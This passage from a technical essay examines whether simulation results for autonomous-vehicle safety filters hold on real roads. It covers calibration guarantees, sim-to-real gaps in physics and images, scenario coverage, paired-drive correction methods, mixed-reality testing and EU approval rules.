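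Using the worst position in each room keeps the guarantee valid when the robot takes a different route. A version that averaged over positions enlarged the boxes by only 0.02 metres. In 30 real room layouts, a four-legged robot avoided collisions in 90% of trials with the larger boxes. With the smaller ones, it failed to detect part of an obstacle in every trial and hit a chair in half of them.

The guarantee assumes that new rooms come from the same distribution as the 400, that obstacles don't move and that the robot knows its own position. These assumptions are harder to satisfy on a road. The numbers are also far from what a car needs. Guaranteeing at most 1 miss in 10,000 environments takes at least 9,999 calibration environments, and the boxes must then be large enough for the worst of them. Even an extra 0.73 metres around every vehicle would use up most of the spare width in an ordinary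 lane.

Some methods try to relax the assumption that new conditions resemble the old ones. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues adapt their safety bound to the conditions in which the system is running. They have tested this on a synthetic perception model and a toy problem with a car on a hill. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) developed ACoFi, a filter that adjusts its caution while driving. It had fewer violations than a filter with a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions. Its guarantee, which they describe as soft, limits the average error rate over a long run, so the errors could still all occur in one situation, such as at the same icy junction.

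## Whether results in simulation hold on the road

Suppose a safety filter has prevented nearly every crash in a large set of simulated scenarios. Its engineers conclude that it will prevent them on the road too. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The simulated car brakes, steers and slides like the real one, even near the limit of its tyres.
2. The network reacts to simulated images as it would to real ones.
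3. The scenarios cover what the car will meet.
4. Other road users respond as real people would.
5. The simulator's definition of failure captures the failures that matter.

If a premise is false, the test can be wrong in either direction. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false confidence, when a simulator hides failures that the real system has, from false alarms, when it produces failures that don't happen in reality. False confidence is more dangerous, but false alarms also do harm, because engineers may make a filter more cautious to prevent crashes that happen only in the simulator. Of the 235 studies of the sim-to-real gap that the paper reviews, only 61 report measurements from more than one of four areas: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. There is therefore little evidence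 on how errors in one area, such as the camera images, change the number of crashes.

### When the brakes are weaker than the model

In the braking example, a last-resort filter that assumes 6 m/s² of braking lets the car hold 15 m/s until it is 18.75 metres from the obstacle. If the road surface allows only 4.5 m/s², the car needs 25 metres to stop, and it hits the obstacle at 7.5 m/s, or 27 km/h. In a simulator that also assumes 6 m/s², the same filter stops the car every time, so more runs would not reveal the problem.

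The smooth filter performs much better. It starts braking at 33.75 metres, so the car has already slowed to about 9.5 m/s when the filter first commands harder braking than the road's grip allows. The car still hits the obstacle, but at only about 1 m/s.

The heavy truck that Alan and colleagues tested is a real case of this, because its brakes lagged behind the command. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured such errors by sending identical commands to a small robot car and its simulated copy. The copy's braking distance was 12% too short. Its right turns were fairly accurate, but its left turns had a radius of about 1 metre instead of 1.8, perhaps because someone had calibrated the model on right turns. The robot moved at walking pace or slower, so these percentages don't carry over to a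 road car. In the braking example, though, a last-resort filter that relied on a braking distance 12% too short would hit the obstacle at about 5 m/s.

Physics errors may matter less for a driving policy than this suggests, because the policy sees the car drift and corrects it, so it can tolerate a crude model. When the researchers gave a planner the exact positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs in the simulator and all eight on the real robot, and the paths differed by only about 0.25 metres. A last-resort filter depends on the physics much more than the policy does, because it acts when there is no room left for correction.

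Engineers can vary the grip in simulation and tune the filter for the most slippery surface in its operational design domain. A filter tuned for a deceleration of 4.5 m/s² would stop the car in time on both surfaces, but on the one with more grip it would brake 6.25 metres earlier than necessary.

### The same network on simulated and real images

The most direct way to test the second premise is to run the same driving system both in a simulator and on a physical vehicle. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) reports such a test with a small-scale car, in which some failures of the driving networks appeared only in the real world. The real car also tended to stray further from its intended path than the simulated one, probably because of changing light, friction and delays in its mechanical parts.

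The 2025 study separated the causes by testing in four ways. In the plain simulator, everything was virtual. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, the real robot moved around an empty track but its driving system received only simulated sensor data. In a mixed-reality test, the system received real sensor data with virtual obstacles inserted. The last test used the real robot and real obstacles.

The researchers compared two driving systems. One was a network that steered from camera images and was trained on about 180,000 real images. The other detected obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them. The hard course had one obstacle in a bend and another just after the bend. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the track.

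| System and course | Simulator | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, hard course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, hard course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Depth sensor, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

For the camera network, the simulator predicted failures on the hard course that didn't happen in reality, and it missed real failures in the unfamiliar room. A developer therefore couldn't correct the results by assuming that the simulator is always too strict or always too lenient.

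The vehicle-in-the-loop results suggest that the simulated images caused the camera network's failures. The network failed every run on the hard course even though the test used the real robot's brakes and steering, and it stopped failing when it received real images with virtual obstacles. The depth-sensor system's failures also came from perception, because they disappeared when the planner received exact obstacle positions.

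The study had few runs and used one toy-sized car, two rooms and a simulator with simple graphics. The researchers acknowledge that these conditions may have exaggerated the gap. They expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, though the problems may be larger or smaller.

More realistic images seem to remove some of the false alarms. In *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) had a camera-based network steer a full-size Volkswagen Passat along a 450-metre residential street in Munich with three bends and parked cars. A separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h. The researchers then rebuilt the street in CARLA and ran the same network there, once with CARLA's ordinary graphics and once with images from Gaussian splatting, fitted to a recording of the street.

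The real car completed all three of its runs, and so did the simulated car with the reconstructed images. With ordinary CARLA graphics, the simulated car failed all three runs after covering 20% to 23% of the route, twice by leaving the road and once by crashing.

This is encouraging evidence that reconstruction can make a simulator less misleading for a camera-based policy. But the real car never failed, so the experiment couldn't show whether the reconstruction would reproduce a real failure. In the reconstruction, the car was also outside the driving corridor for 67% of its path, by about half a metre on average, whereas the real car never left it. This didn't stop the car from completing the route, but a filter that monitors the distance to parked cars could make different decisions if the car were half a metre further over.

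### Hazards that nobody simulated

Crashes in simulation are evidence about the road only if the scenarios resemble what happens there. Waymo's *simulation city* (2021) calls for simulated conditions that are statistically representative of the real world. A set of scenarios can be unrepresentative because it leaves out a hazard or includes it much too rarely.

Simulated tests can also miss failures that occur between the conditions they include. For example, a policy that stays in its lane in clear weather and in thick fog may leave it in thin fog. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) checked steering networks with both formal verification and simulated drives in clear weather, fog, darkness and low sun. The verification results suggested possible failures between the tested cases, which the drives alone would have missed.

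Generative world models can fill in some of the missing hazards. Waymo (2026) uses one to create rare and complex scenes that its cars may not yet have encountered, and describes the result as a more rigorous safety benchmark. These scenes should broaden a test set, but they may not look or unfold as real events would, and this is hardest to check for events that nobody has recorded.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, raised this objection in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026): "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" The objection is strong for learned safety filters. If the filter and the model that generates the simulated scenes both learn from recordings that contain no overturned lorries, the model may draw one inaccurately, but in a way that matches what the filter has learned.

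Waymo answered with its record on the road. At that point its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver and, by its own count, had a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers would have had. This is good evidence that Waymo's methods as a whole produce a safe driver. It is much weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate, because Waymo also tests on real roads and can use those tests to correct what the simulator got wrong.

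Developers can at least estimate how much their scenarios leave out. They can take road drives that they didn't use to build the test set and count how many contain an event that the test set lacks. If 1,000 such drives contain none, fewer than about 0.3% of similar drives are likely to contain one. This estimate doesn't extend to other cities or seasons.

### The driver behind

A safety filter affects the people around the car, especially when it brakes hard. Suppose the car in the braking example has another car 12 metres behind it, also travelling at 15 m/s. The filter brakes at 6 m/s² and stops just short of the obstacle. If the driver behind reacts after half a second and brakes equally hard, that car stops with 4.5 metres to spare. If the driver takes one second to react, the car behind hits the filtered car at 6 m/s.

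The reaction time assumed in the simulator therefore determines whether the intervention counts as preventing a crash or causing a new one. None of the usual kinds of simulated traffic shows how quickly real drivers would react. Cars under log replay don't react at all, rule-based traffic reacts as quickly as its programmer chose, and self-play traffic, as Yin and colleagues note, is not human traffic.

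Developers can compare simulated reaction times and following distances with recordings of real traffic. This works for ordinary driving, for which there is plenty of data, but less well for the moments after a filter intervenes, because few recordings show people responding to a car that suddenly brakes for something they haven't noticed. Some drivers may also learn to leave more room behind automated cars, in which case a simulator based on older recordings would overestimate the risk of rear-end collisions.

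### Failures that don't involve contact

A simulator finds only the failures its designers programmed it to detect. AlpaSim's safety rules, for example, don't cover red lights or rear-end collisions caused by needless braking. Some real failures involve no contact. Hard braking can throw a standing bus passenger to the floor. A cyclist may swerve to avoid a car and fall without touching it, but a simulator that moves cyclists as solid boxes can't represent the fall.

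Contact and road departure are still sensible places to start because they are serious, easy to define and simple to compute from the true state. Engineers can add near misses or harsh braking when they know which ones matter. But whether the cyclist falls depends on how a person reacts, so a better definition of failure won't help much if the simulated people behave unrealistically. Road tests help because safety drivers and passengers report problems nobody had thought to measure.

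### Matching the ranking or the failure rate

Suppose cars using three versions of a safety filter crash in 1, 2 and 3 out of 1,000 simulated drives, and in 3, 6 and 9 out of 1,000 similar drives on the road. The simulator ranks the versions correctly, so it is useful for choosing among them. But its crash rates are a third of those on the road, so it is unsuitable for deciding whether the best version is safe enough to release.

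A simulator can also estimate crash rates accurately but rank two versions in the wrong order. For example, if the versions crash in 2.0 and 2.1 out of 1,000 real drives, the simulator might estimate 2.1 and 2.0.

NVIDIA has made two comparisons of whether driving policies rank the same in different simulators. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* tested four policies in 501 scenes, both with reconstructed images from NuRec and with generated video in their place. Ranked by collisions and road departures combined, the policies came out in the same order in both simulators. The best was a driving network built from OmniDreams itself, followed by versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 that used four, two and one of its cameras.

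*Instant NuRec* did the same for its faster reconstructions. Five policy configurations (the three versions of Alpamayo 1.5, an earlier Alpamayo model and a policy called VaVAM) each drove 140 scenes six times. The ranking was again identical to NuRec's.

Two unrelated rankings of five policies would agree exactly only once in 120 times, so the match is unlikely to be luck. But the test is fairly easy, because a network would be expected to drive worse with fewer cameras. A harder test would compare five policies of nearly equal quality.

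Neither comparison involved a real car. In both, the researchers changed only the source of the images and kept the traffic, the car's physics and the scoring the same, so any error in those parts affected both simulators equally and couldn't make their results differ. If AlpaSim's brakes were too strong, for example, every policy would avoid some crashes that would happen on the road, and the two simulators' results would still match.

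*NVIDIA OmniDreams* argues that NuRec is a good stand-in for the road because incidents count only within 4 metres of the recorded path, where NuRec's images are close to the original recording. That is a fair but incomplete argument for the images. In tests by Wu and colleagues, which used other reconstruction methods, even reconstructions of recorded moments changed a driving network's planned path. The argument also doesn't cover the physics or the behaviour of other drivers. The experiment shows that a developer can replace NuRec with OmniDreams and probably choose the same policy, but it doesn't show whether that policy is also the best on the road.

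### What developers have compared with the road

Controlled comparisons between simulation and the road are rare because they are hard to carry out. *DriveE2E* (2025) explains that traffic at a real junction never repeats exactly, and that controlling it artificially could endanger other people. Researchers also have to adapt the policy to the real car's sensors, computer and controls, so the system they test on the road may differ from the one they simulated.

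*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi, contains the clearest published comparison of how driving policies rank in simulation and on the road. Xiaomi tested six versions of a policy in a generative simulator and in real vehicles, and they ranked in the same order in both. The paper gives hazardous lane changes and late braking as examples, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84. These are presumably negative because a higher score in the simulator went with fewer such events on the road.

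This is much better evidence than agreement between simulators, but it comes from only six versions, so the measured correlation of 0.84 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.98. The paper gives results for two kinds of event as examples, so it's unclear how well the simulator predicted others. It also doesn't report how often the events happened in each setting, so we can't tell whether the simulator's failure rates were right.

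Other developers have reported results without giving figures. XPENG's researchers write in *X-World 1.6* (2026) that internal road testers noticed improvements in a policy trained in their simulator. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the British company Wayve says that early studies with its GAIA-3 world model closely match real driving results.

Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, has published a number. Its founder, Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, argues that comparing overall statistics isn't enough. A truck could brake hard equally often in both settings but for different reasons, for example because it sees non-existent pedestrians in the simulator and mistakes scraps of tyre for obstacles on the road. Waabi therefore recreates individual real drives in its simulator, lets the same software drive them, and compares the two paths:

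- realism score = (1 − average relative distance between the paths) × 100

Waabi reports a score of 99.7%. Comparing the same drive in simulation and on the road is a better method than comparing statistics, and I think other developers should adopt it. The score is harder to interpret. If the distance is relative to how far the truck drove, 0.3% of a 500-metre drive is 1.5 metres, more than the gap between an ordinary car and either edge of its lane. The score is also an average, so it would still be 99.7% if 990 out of 1,000 drives matched perfectly and ten differed by 30%. Those ten might be the drives with an emergency, which matter most. The article's examples are all ordinary manoeuvres, such as changing lanes for a vehicle on the shoulder.

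### Correcting a simulator with paired drives

Paired drives can also make an inaccurate simulator useful. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a project led by NVIDIA, uses them to estimate an average for driving on the road, such as how often a car brakes hard.

Suppose a developer recreates 100 road drives in a simulator. The car braked hard an average of 0.7 times per drive on the road but 0.5 times in the simulator. In 10,000 more simulated drives of the same kind, the average was 0.6. The developer can estimate the road rate by adding the difference between the two simulated averages to the road figure, which gives 0.7 + (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.8. The simulator underestimates hard braking in both sets of drives, but subtracting one average from the other cancels this error. The remaining difference corrects for the original 100 drives being slightly easier than usual.

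The full method also scales the simulated values to get the most precise estimate. With n paired drives and k further simulated ones, the variance of the estimate is then the variance from road drives alone multiplied by

- 1 − ρ² · k / (k + n)

where ρ is the correlation between the road and simulator results across the paired drives. With n = 100, k = 10,000 and ρ = 0.9, the estimate is as precise as one from about 500 road drives. With ρ = 0.5, it is worth only about 133. The accuracy of the simulator therefore becomes something that developers can measure, and a poor simulator gains them little without misleading them.

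The method works best for events that are common enough to appear in the road drives. If none of the 100 drives ends in a crash, they contain no information about how simulated crashes relate to real ones. Luo and colleagues say that rare, severe outcomes and known weaknesses need separate tests. For a safety filter, developers could apply the method to something more frequent, such as how often the filter intervenes or how close the car comes to an obstacle.

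### Real cars with virtual obstacles

Developers can also test some of the premises without waiting for real emergencies. In a mixed-reality test of a safety filter, the car drives at speed on an empty track towards an obstacle that exists only in its camera images. A tracking system measures the car's position so that a program can draw the obstacle into each image from the correct viewpoint. If the filter fails, the car hits nothing. The brakes, tyres, delays and lighting are real, so the test would reveal a filter that overestimates the road's grip.

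In the small-car study, mixed reality produced the same number of failures as the real runs in every row of the table. On the hard course, the camera network's path differed from its path in the real runs by 0.30 metres in mixed reality, compared with 3.25 metres in the simulator. Mixed-reality images had a structural similarity to real images of 0.93, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.21 for fully simulated images.

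The obstacle, the part of the image the filter most needs to judge correctly, is still artificial. It also has to appear in exactly the right place. When the researchers compared virtual obstacles with real ones in the same positions, the overlap fell from 0.75 at 40 centimetres to 0.29 at 160 centimetres. A road car's filter has to react from 20 or 30 metres away, where a small error in the camera's measured direction shifts the virtual obstacle by a large part of its width. The virtual cars in Xiao and colleagues' road tests relied on centimetre-accurate positioning.

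Mixed reality needs a vehicle, a track and precise tracking for every run, so developers can't use it for thousands of scenarios, but they can use a simulator to choose the most informative ones. Stocco and colleagues suggest starting with the scenarios that a network passed in simulation with the least certainty, because these passes seem most likely to be false. Towed foam targets go further by adding a real object to the camera image, but they limit the test to speeds and angles at which hitting the target won't damage the car.

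### What regulators require

European rules already treat the credibility of a simulator as something a manufacturer has to demonstrate. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, adopted in August 2022, covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. It accepts virtual tests as part of the evidence if the manufacturer shows that its simulation tools are credible in five respects:

- what the tools can do, and what risks come with relying on them
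- how accurately they reproduce the data they are meant to match
- whether their data and algorithms are sound
- what training and experience their users need
- how well they suit the system being assessed and its operational design domain

Guidelines from UNECE, the United Nations body that develops international vehicle regulations, contain the same list. Under this approach, a simulator is credible only for specific conditions. For example, if a manufacturer showed that its simulator predicts braking on dry roads at up to 50 km/h, that would support virtual tests of a filter in those conditions but not on ice.

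The approach fits simulators with explicit physics better than generative ones, because an engineer can compare a tyre model with measurements on a test track and state where it stops being accurate. A generated video has no separate parts to check in this way, and a new version of the network may change every image. EVMagz reports that Wayve and the University of Warwick are studying whether models such as GAIA-3 can be used in formal safety evaluations, in a UK government-funded project called DriveSafeSim.
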